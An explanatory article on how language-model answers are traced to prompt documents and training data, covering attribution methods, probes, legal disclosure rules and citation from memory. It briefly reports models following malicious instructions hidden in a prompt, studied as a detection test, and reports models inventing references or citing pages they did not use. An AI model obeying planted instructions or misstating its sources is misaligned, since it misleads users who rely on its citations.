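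The method needs few deletions because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* sentences out of *d* matter, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. That takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the runs can happen in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the answer.

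Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models and three datasets. Removing the sentences it ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the answer more than removing those chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity of wording. The method also detects tampering. When they hid malicious instructions in the text and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

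### Why removal fails when the model already knows

Suppose the prompt contains a tourist page that gives the opening year of the bridge and describes its lighting, and the model answers "1932". The probabilities here are invented, and the scores ignore the LASSO penalty:

| Situation | Probability of "1932" with the year in the prompt | Probability without it | Score of the sentence giving the year |
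|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the year | 98% | 2% | 7.8 |
| The model learned the year in training | 99% | 97% | 1.1 |
| The model never learned the year, and two sentences give it | 98% | 2% | 3.9 each |

In the first row, the logit is 3.9 with the sentence and −3.9 without it, a difference of 7.8. In the second row, the same sentence supports the same answer but scores only 1.1, and the penalty would shrink that further, perhaps to zero, which is the score of the sentence about lighting. The third row shows a related problem, in which two sentences give the same information. Deleting one matters only when the other is deleted too, so each gets half the score. Deleting them one at a time would give both a score of zero.

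The low score in the second row is right by the definition of influence, since the page made almost no difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as unintuitive behavior rather than an error. But the score would be the same whether the model ignored the page or copied the year from it despite already knowing the year. Using probabilities instead of the wording of the answer therefore doesn't solve the bridge problem.

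Low scores can also lead a system to discard evidence that a user needs to check the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a passage explaining that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove it.

### Four removal methods before and after learning

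In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model learns the relevant material. They compared three models before and after fine-tuning on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages that GPT-4o joined into one continuous document. Three of the passages come from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from texts left out of it.

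The tests covered ContextCite and three other methods. AttriBoT approximates the effect of deleting one passage at a time, TracLLM searches long prompts for the passages with the largest effect, and TokenShapley scores individual tokens using the model's internal states.

One measure, ranking agreement, compares how a method ranks the passages before and after fine-tuning, giving most weight to the top of the list. Identical rankings score 1. A second measure tests whether the top-ranked passages contain what the original model needs. If *A* is the model's accuracy with all the passages, with none, with only the top few, or with everything except the top few, the evidence score is

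$$\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}}$$

The first fraction is the share of the benefit that the top passages provide alone, and the second is the share that disappears without them. These are the results, with the evidence score for the top three passages:

| Method | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 32B | Evidence, Llama 3 8B | Evidence, Qwen3 8B | Evidence, Qwen3 32B |
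|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

TracLLM was best overall at finding useful passages, but its rankings were among the least stable. No method scored above 0.48 on the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is high only if both are high. After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer but barely changed for TokenShapley.

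Standard tests don't reveal the problem because they also work by deleting text. ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 between predicted and actual effects on three ordinary datasets, but a deletion has little effect when the model already knows the answer.

Trinh and colleagues treat the unstable rankings as a failure because they think a passage supporting the correct answer should score highly whether or not the model has learned the same information. That is a reasonable requirement for a measure of support, but a good influence score should change if the model relies less on the passage after fine-tuning.

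They also adapted the methods to predict whether each passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. A score near chance was likely because the test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly with no passages, so removing any passage, from either collection, should have had little effect. The result confirms that removal can't separate the two sources once the answer is in the weights, but it doesn't show how well removal would work on questions where the model needs the prompt.

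### Reading the source from internal states

A model's internal states might show which source it used when its output doesn't. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these states as input, to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the prompt. Training the probe required examples whose source was certain, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* presents AttriWiki, a procedure for generating them.

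AttriWiki starts with passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selects up to three names from each. It then prompts the target model for each name in three different ways, without showing the passage. If the model can produce the name, the procedure removes every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to complete a sentence such as "The bridge is called ..." from memory. Otherwise, the name stays in the passage, where the model has to read it, and the procedure removes a different name so that a gap doesn't reveal which kind of example it is.

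This yielded between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models. The main probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of the model's layers:

$$p(\text{memory}) = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top} \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell + b\right)$$

Here **h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the internal state at layer *ℓ*, *α*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the weight that the probe learns for that layer, **w** and *b* are the classifier's other learned numbers, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. Brink and colleagues took the internal states at the first token of the answer for all the results in this table:

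| Model | New AttriWiki examples (F1) | Answer only in the passage (accuracy) | No passage (accuracy) | Passage contradicts memory (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.912 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.793 |

F1 combines precision and recall, has a maximum of 1, and is averaged here over the two sources. Using the last token of the name instead raised the score on new AttriWiki examples to between 0.935 and 0.958. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording provides some information about the source, but far too little to explain these results.

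The results in the third and fourth columns are less impressive than they look. SQuAD passages always contain the answer and WebQuestions has no passages, so a probe that detected only whether there was a passage would score perfectly on both datasets. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. In a harder test, the unrelated passages happened to contain the answer. The linear probe scored 0.724, and a more complex probe scored 0.541, which is close to guessing. This suggests that the linear probe detects something about the source, though a matching word in the passage can still mislead it.

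The most important case for unfaithful citation is when the passage and the model's weights both contain the answer. In this case, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage, which would mean that models mostly use the passage even when they could answer from their weights. This is plausible and broadly in line with the small shares of memory-based claims that Abbas and colleagues found when they changed the dates in passages. But Brink and colleagues trained the probe only on examples with one available source, and when both are available, there is no known correct label to check its output against.

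The probe also has practical limits. Each model needs its own probe, using it requires access to the model's internal states, and it works best when the answer is a name. Where a probe is available, it could help a system decide whether to trace an answer to training data or to retrieved documents.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user without access to a model's internal states can ask it whether it used the document. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answer this question, using two OLMo and two Qwen models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and 155 simple facts, such as capitals and authors. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to label the source of its answer as "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (its memory).

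When given the document "The capital of France is Tokyo", the models answered "Tokyo" and reported "context" as the source. When given an irrelevant document, they answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge". The researchers wanted to know whether a model infers the source afterwards by comparing its answer with the document, or uses information retained from producing the answer.

The researchers tested this by editing the model's cache, which holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. The model uses these vectors when it processes later tokens. After the model had answered but before it was asked about the source, the researchers deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with another document's. None of the four models changed any of its reports about the source, even though the models could quote the replacement document.

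Next, they took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents, only one of which supported the answer. When they copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, the report changed to match the run the vectors came from in 100% of cases. On longer Wikipedia paragraphs, this happened 97.2% to 100% of the time.

The report therefore depends on traces left by the earlier computation, and these traces are also somewhat connected to whether a model answers from the document or from memory. The researchers identified a direction in the value vectors that distinguishes runs with supporting documents from runs with irrelevant ones. Shifting the vectors along this direction while the model was answering changed its answer from the document's version to the remembered one in 71% of cases for the smaller OLMo model and 51% for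 the smaller Qwen model. Shifting them the opposite way changed the remembered answer to the document's version in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively, although random changes of the same size did so for 24% of the OLMo answers.

None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the answer and report they expected, which was at least 92% of runs in most conditions. For a document stating that the capital of France is Paris, the expected report was "context". But the models had already named the capital correctly without the document, so the answer could equally have come from memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was present.

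### Does a reader need faithful citations?

A reader who only wants to check when a bridge opened needs a page that supports the date, whether or not the model used that page. This objection to research on whether models use the documents they cite seems right for a single claim. Fortunately, support is also much easier to measure than use.

Readers don't always check citations. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which participants trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, while participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. However, random citations would mostly also fail a test of whether the cited document supports the answer, so the experiment is a reason to check for support. Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust, but acknowledge that the effect of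 misleading citations on users still needs testing.

The stronger case for faithfulness concerns answers that nobody has checked yet. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers refund questions from memory and cites the matching page of the refund policy. Its citations will support its answers until the airline changes the policy, when the chatbot may give the old rule and cite the new page. Checking last month's answers against their citations would not reveal this risk, but changing the policy page and asking again would.

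Faithfulness also affects which sources a reader sees. If a model produces the date 1932 first and then searches for a page that supports it, it may cite a tourist page that gives 1932 and leave out a local history site that gives 1931. The tourist page supports the claim, but the reader doesn't learn that the date is disputed.

Knowing what influenced an answer may help with checking it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge whether its own answers were correct, and it did so better when it saw only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest than when it saw the whole text. Part of the improvement may come from having less to read, since the comparison didn't include an equally short selection of supporting sentences.

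Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or list "model memory" as the source. In the bridge example, the reader would then know that the year didn't come from the tourist page, but wouldn't know that the model learned it from the encyclopedia article.

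## Why trace an output to training data?

People want to trace outputs to training data for at least five purposes. These purposes call for different evidence, though advocates often present them as a single case. Some require evidence of support or influence. Others require only proof that a work was in the training set (presence) or that the model can be made to reproduce the work's text (extraction).

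| Purpose | Question to answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting authors | Whose work shaped this answer? | Influence |
| Checking an answer | Does any reliable document confirm it? | Support |
| Correcting errors and bias | Which documents caused this output? | Influence |
| Understanding what a model knows | Did the model recall this or work it out? | Presence, then influence |
| Settling copyright and privacy disputes | Did the developer use this work, and can the model reproduce it? | Presence or extraction |

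### Credit for authors

Huang and Chang object that when a model produces something valuable from its weights, the people it learned from get no credit. Credit can be worth money. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of open copyright licenses, points out in *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) that links bring websites visitors, who bring advertising and subscription income. In a law review article, Geddes (2026) suggests that Congress could require developers to disclose copyrighted training data in the metadata of each output. Someone who liked a generated picture could then find the artists whose style it resembles.

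Appearing in the training data is too weak a basis for credit. Weinberg (2024) asks whether being listed as one of 3 billion data points is attribution in any meaningful sense, and whether a list of calculus problems deserves the same credit for a generated poem as pages of poetry do. To distinguish between such sources, a credit system has to measure how much each one influenced the output.

Even a perfect measure of influence could lead to crediting the wrong person. In the bridge example, the encyclopedia article may have taken the year from a historian's book that was not in the training data. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026), Silvello discusses "transitive credit", in which some of the credit for a work goes to the works it drew on, but the existing mechanisms operate only within curated databases that record where each entry came from. Web pages usually lack such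 records. A page can contain one person's article, another's comments and a third's photographs, and the developer may know only the page's address.

### Checking an answer when nothing was retrieved

This is the weakest of the five arguments, because any reliable page that supports the answer will do, and a web search can find one after the model has answered. The training document may even be a worse choice. Huang and Chang warn that it may be out of date, because training data stops at a fixed point, and if the answer is wrong, it may be the source of the mistake.

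The training text is more useful when the supporting page has disappeared from the web. It could also help a reader find out what kind of source the model relied on, such as whether a dosage came from a medical textbook or a forum post. A supporting page can't show what influenced the output, because models sometimes cite pages they didn't use.

### Finding the cause of errors and bias

Suppose a model keeps giving the wrong year for a bridge. The developer could delete every training document that contains that year, but this would help only if those documents caused the error. The model might instead have confused two bridges with similar names, in which case every document it learned from could be correct. To find the cause, the developer needs to know which documents influenced the answer.

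Tracing a single wrong date to its cause may not be worth the effort, because the developer can train the model on the right answer without knowing where the wrong one came from. The case for tracing is stronger when a bias affects thousands of answers, because nobody can correct them one at a time. It is also stronger for developers than for outsiders, since developers have the training data.

Huang and Chang also argue that citations help readers. In their example, a model states that women are better suited than men to caregiving, and a citation shows that this is a source's claim rather than the model's opinion. This seems risky because the model may have learned the stereotype from thousands of texts. Citing one of them would then misrepresent where the stereotype came from, and might make the claim look better founded than it is.

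### Understanding what a model knows

When a model solves a difficult problem, researchers want to know whether the solution was in its training data. Finding it there would cast doubt on the result, though it wouldn't prove that the model relied on it. Showing that the solution was absent is harder, because researchers would need the complete training set and a search that also catches paraphrases and translations. Creative Commons notes that outsiders have more difficulty studying or reproducing a model without access to its training data.

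### Evidence in copyright and privacy disputes

A copyright dispute can concern the copies a developer made for training, the model itself, or an output. A claim about the training copies depends on whether the work was in the training data, while a claim about an output depends mainly on how closely it resembles the work. A claim about the model itself is harder to resolve because nobody can identify a book by looking at the weights.

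Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which generated nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when they gave it a short snippet from the book's opening. The output was a 99.2% match to the original text. When they tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel also in Llama's training data, the model wrote a different story, although it correctly named characters who weren't in the prompt. It had evidently learned something about the book, but Lemley and Cooper conclude that it contains no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current extraction methods can show.

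Some works fall in between. A model might reproduce a passage from one of them only once in 1,000 attempts. That is still far too often to be chance, because the probability of generating a passage word for word was at most 10<sup>−16</sup> for similar books that the model had not seen in training. So in machine learning terms, the model has memorized the passage. Lemley and Cooper nevertheless think that if extraction takes thousands of attempts, the model probably does not contain a copy in the legal sense, because its weights hold a set of ingredients that only occasionally combine into the work.

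They call this conclusion tentative, and the boundary is hard to draw. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can still be the most likely continuation if every alternative is much less likely. A procedure that searches for the most probable text may then return the passage every time. Whether a model contains a copy could therefore depend on how someone tries to extract it, and the answer could change as researchers invent better methods, even though the weights stay the same.

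No US court has yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Even a model that contains a copy might be lawful in the US. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts could dismiss a copy as trivial if users can't practically extract it, or accept it as fair use, as two district courts accepted training on books. (Lemley formerly represented the defendants in both cases.) *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for judging harm by a model's outputs instead. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer such a rule, but doubt that it is current US law.

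Extraction can also prove that a text was in the training data, as when a model reproduces hundreds of pages of a novel. Failure to extract a text is only weak evidence that it was absent, as *Sandman Slim* shows. Influence is largely irrelevant to whether a text was present, because if the training set held several copies of a novel, removing one might change nothing, and the model could still recite the book.

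Privacy disputes are similar. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their medical records needs proof that the records were in the training data, and someone who fears that the model will reveal them needs to test whether they can be extracted. Neither needs to know which documents influenced a particular answer.

### What the EU and California require

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". One purpose of the rule, according to Recital 107, is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The recital suggests that providers list their main data collections and describe the rest in narrative form. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and must take account of trade secrets. The European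 Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers that collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. AIAL, which assesses the summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency* project, has found 80 and graded 64. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A+. AIAL found no summary for another 46 models that need one, according to its preliminary analysis.

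California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code requires developers to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites before they make a generative AI system available to Californians. It lists twelve items, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information
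- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The section exempts systems that serve only to ensure security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. It doesn't define "high-level". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the section has no provisions to protect trade secrets.

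Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case proceeds. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he reasoned that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but that xAI hadn't shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'.

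The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had published no decision by November 28. The duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement for now, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional questions.

### Why a dataset summary attributes no single output

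A developer's summary of training data might list Wikipedia, a collection of digitized books and a thousand websites. That list is the same for every output. If the model states the year a bridge opened, the list doesn't identify which page gave the year, so it doesn't support the answer. It also doesn't measure how much any source influenced the answer.

If a summary names a public dataset, an author can search it for their book to get a lead on whether the model was trained on it. But neither law requires a list of individual works, and some disclosures are too broad to provide even a lead. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California disclosure groups its data into categories such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, so an illustrator couldn't use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

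### The costs of citing training data

Citing training data for every statement would make the important sources hard to find among trivial ones. Huang and Chang propose citing anything that isn't general knowledge. Under this rule, the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun needs no source, but the rotation speed of the fastest-spinning stars does. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as general knowledge is difficult. The rule also doesn't cover many outputs, such as a story whose style was influenced by hundreds of novelists.

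Citations could also expose private information. A training set may contain a page with someone's home address, and a citation would lead a malicious user to it. A developer could withhold such citations, but the attribution would then be incomplete in the cases where a person might most want to know that the model had learned from their data.

A citation can also make a false claim look verified, either because the citation is wrong or because it correctly points to an unreliable page. Retrieved documents have the same problem, but readers can at least open them. When a citation points to a training document that nobody outside the company can see, readers have to take much more on trust.

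### When the training data is secret

Developers have disclosed little about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of lawsuits. Silvello considers training data attribution realistic only for open models with documented training sets. That is largely true for outside researchers, but a developer could run the calculation privately and publish only the results, which nobody else could check. ProRata, a company that bases payments to publishers on attribution, hasn't published its methods, and Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this makes their accuracy hard to judge.

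In that article, Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined are nevertheless optimistic. They argue that AI systems can credit their sources well enough that developers shouldn't treat missing attribution as an unavoidable result of the technology. Systems now retrieve documents that they can link to, research on influence is progressing, regulators are demanding more disclosure, and users expect to see sources.

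The case is convincing for retrieved documents, where links already work and better design could fill many of the gaps. It is much weaker for training data. Hardinges and Bejan acknowledge that influence estimates quickly become unreliable as models grow, that different methods tend to disagree, and that an influential training example often lacks its author's name. Their best answer to the missing names is to build models from curated data with persistent identifiers that link to sources. Developers would have to do this when they assemble the training set, because they can't easily recover the names afterwards.

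## Can a model cite its training documents from memory?

A language model can name a source without retrieving anything, because it can generate a reference from its weights like any other text. Without training for this task, models often cite sources that don't exist. Researchers have therefore tried attaching an identifier to each training document, so that a model learns to name the document when it states facts from it.

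### Invented references

In 2023, Zuccon and colleagues found that 86% of the references ChatGPT gave from memory were fictitious, according to *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Rates varied with the task and the model. When Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026).

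Newer models do better on average, but results vary widely between models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Depending on the model, 10.2% to 98.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the combined figure was 35.3%.

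Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, only 51.7% listed the authors correctly. In the rest, the model usually got the first author right and made up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. The test may be harder than ordinary use, though. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious paper to fill the gap.

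Naser tested ten commercial models in four academic fields and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a slightly lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. These rates are probably a little too high, because a check of 75 references classed as invented found that eight were real.

None of the ten models gave formal references unless the prompt asked for them. But *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which tested open models on mathematics, found that those released in 2026 cite far more than their predecessors from 2025. Readers therefore see more invented references per answer, even where the share that are invented hasn't risen. The paper conjectures, plausibly, that the increase comes from training with search tools. Developers reward models for citing what they find, and the habit may persist when there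 is no search tool.

The strongest models almost never invent sources when citing Thai law from memory. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions based on Thai court decisions and checked every section of law they cited. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53.0%.

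However, a statute is easier to cite than a research paper. If a code has sections numbered from 1 to 1,000, a model needs only the code's name and any number in that range to cite a real section. But a real section is not always the right one. Measured against the sections that the court relied on, the citations of 12 of the 13 proprietary models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60, although some of the other sections they cited may also have been relevant.

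### Which references a model remembers

Models recall famous work best. Algaba and colleagues generated 274,000 references with GPT-4o and found that 40% to 50% were real. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field, according to a summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% of those on less familiar disorders.

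A model can learn the reference for a much-cited paper from the bibliographies of thousands of other papers, without training on the paper itself. So a correct reference from memory doesn't show that the paper was in the training data, let alone that the model learned the claim from it. A model that gives 1932 as the opening year of a bridge might cite a standard history of bridges because other texts about bridges cite it.

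In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared citation from memory with retrieval on medical questions. They first asked three models to answer and cite from memory. Then they had the models answer without citations and used a search over 24.6 million biomedical documents to attach sources to each statement. From memory, the two smaller models gave citations that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its citations correctly, but they all dated from before 2018. With retrieval, GPT-4o's answers had a citation recall of 79.7% and a precision of 81.0%.

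The citations from memory have no matching scores, because the researchers couldn't automatically obtain the text of the articles that the models named. The comparison is still a good reason to prefer retrieval for checking medical claims, but the search ran after the models had written their answers, so it couldn't trace where the answers came from.

### Attaching an identifier to each document

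A model might do better if its training data linked each fact to its document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document gives facts about two to four people, such as where one studied and where another works. Its identifier joins the first three letters of each person's last name, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

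The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, further in two stages. They first trained it on the documents with their identifiers inserted. They then trained it on questions about half of the documents, each paired with an answer and the identifier of the document that supports it. The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to cite identifiers that had appeared in its training only during the first stage. The software restricted it to existing identifiers, so it could not invent one.

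The position of the identifier turned out to matter a great deal. When each document had its identifier only once, at the beginning or the end, the model could answer the questions but did poorly at citing documents from the untrained half. A model that always sees the identifier after the last sentence learns to predict it from everything in the document:

$$P(\text{identifier} \mid \text{fact}_1, \text{fact}_2, \ldots, \text{fact}_n)$$

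At test time, it has just a question and its own answer, which together amount to one fact:

$$P(\text{identifier} \mid \text{fact}_i)$$

Learning the first probability doesn't teach the model the second. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better because it ties the identifier more closely to individual facts. Even then, the second identifier in a document follows two facts and the third follows three. The researchers therefore also trained the model on copies of each document with the sentences shuffled, and citation improved only when they did so. Shuffling probably helps because it gives each fact a chance to come first, where the identifier follows only that fact.

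With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. For 47.3% of those correct answers, it ranked the correct identifier first, so it gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42% of all questions.

Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which rarely contains strings like "bro-goo-aus-joh". Khalifa and colleagues found an alternative that needs fewer training tokens. The identifier appears once, at the end of the document, and the model learns to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then name the source. This gave reasonable citations and hurt ordinary text prediction less, but the model has to write much more for each answer.

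Since the identifiers contain parts of names, the model might have guessed them from the name in the question. The researchers compared the ten highest-ranked identifiers for questions about different people with the same last name and found an average overlap of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model evidently did not rely on the last name alone, but it could still have used the name to narrow the choice. For example, its top candidates for a question about Adelyn West included "jen-lyn-wes" and "jen-wes-bur".

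A more convincing test used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers. The model ranked the correct number first for 39.8% of the questions it answered correctly, so most of its ability to cite doesn't depend on clues in the identifier.

### Training from source to fact and from fact to source

Real documents are longer than these biographies, and questions about them rarely repeat their wording. Huang and colleagues collected about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictitious articles written after the models' original training. They identified each document by its title and had a language model write a new title where one was missing or duplicated.

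Adding the title at the end of each stretch of text, which they call passive indexing, hardly worked. Repeating it after each fact, which had worked for the biographies, was little better. Their own method, active indexing, adds synthetic training text of two kinds:

- **From source to fact:** A language model picks out names and concepts in a document, writes questions that mention its title, and answers them from the text. For example, a question might ask when the bridge opened according to an article called "Bridges of the North".
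- **From fact to source:** The system groups a passage with two to four related passages from other documents. A language model then writes a question that draws on several of them and an answer that cites a title for each statement.

The first kind of text came to 1.28 billion tokens and the second to 1.47 billion. Together they added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as much as the original documents. After this training, the researchers taught the models to answer questions with citations. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1, which received only a few examples in its prompt. All figures are citation precision in percent:

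| Training | Wikipedia (ASQA) | Web pages (ELI5) | Scientific papers (SciQAG) | Fictitious articles (RepliQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Source to fact only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Fact to source only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active indexing, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
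| GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

For Wikipedia and web pages, an entailment model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. For the other two, a citation counted only if it named the document the question came from. Training from fact to source helped most, as expected, because a model that cites a source for its own answer has to get from a fact to its source.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 on scientific papers, even though its answers there were much better than Qwen's, with a correctness score of 93.0 against 66.6. But the comparison favors Qwen, because it had trained on the papers and the software restricted it to their titles, while GPT-4.1 could write any title. GPT-4.1 had almost no chance on web pages, since a language model had made up some of the titles. It did much better on Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Even Qwen without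 training on the documents scored 20.0% there.

Active indexing also gave Qwen about eight times as much text as passive indexing did, which might seem enough to explain the gains. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave a passively indexed model more passes over the fictitious articles and measured how often each model ranked the right title first, in percent:

| Training | Given the whole document | Given part of it | Given a question and the correct answer | Given a question and the model's own answer |
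|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Passive indexing, more passes | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Active indexing | 95.2 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

More passes over the documents helped the models memorize which title belongs to which document, but made them slightly worse at citing sources for their answers. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same failure with one identifier per document. Paraphrasing the documents in various ways helped more than repeating them, but less than active indexing, so the models also needed practice at using titles as citations.

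### Ruling out guesses from the title

A title describes its document, so a model could cite correctly by choosing the title closest in meaning to its answer. To check for this on the fictitious articles, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity in meaning to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title was closer.

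They then divided the questions into four groups according to this rank. Citation precision was 55.9% in the group where the correct title was easiest to guess, and still 40.0% in the hardest group, where the correct title ranked 761st on average. Guessing from titles helps but can't account for most of the correct citations, at least in this collection. The researchers didn't run the same test on the scientific papers, where correct titles may be easier to guess.

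Some of the errors look like guesses. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", but the answer was in an article titled "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward".

### From small collections to a full training set

Even with active indexing, most citations from memory are wrong. The highest precision in the main tests was 40.9%, from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 answering Wikipedia questions. The scoring counted only the expected document as correct, but this explains only a small share of the errors. When the researchers examined citations for the fictitious articles, 7% of answers cited a different document that also supported the answer.

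Citation from memory can still improve, since larger models cited better and, in a test on the fictitious articles alone, precision was still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the length of the originals. Once trained, the model cites with almost no extra computation, whereas the retrieval system in the comparison processed about 130 times as much input for each question.

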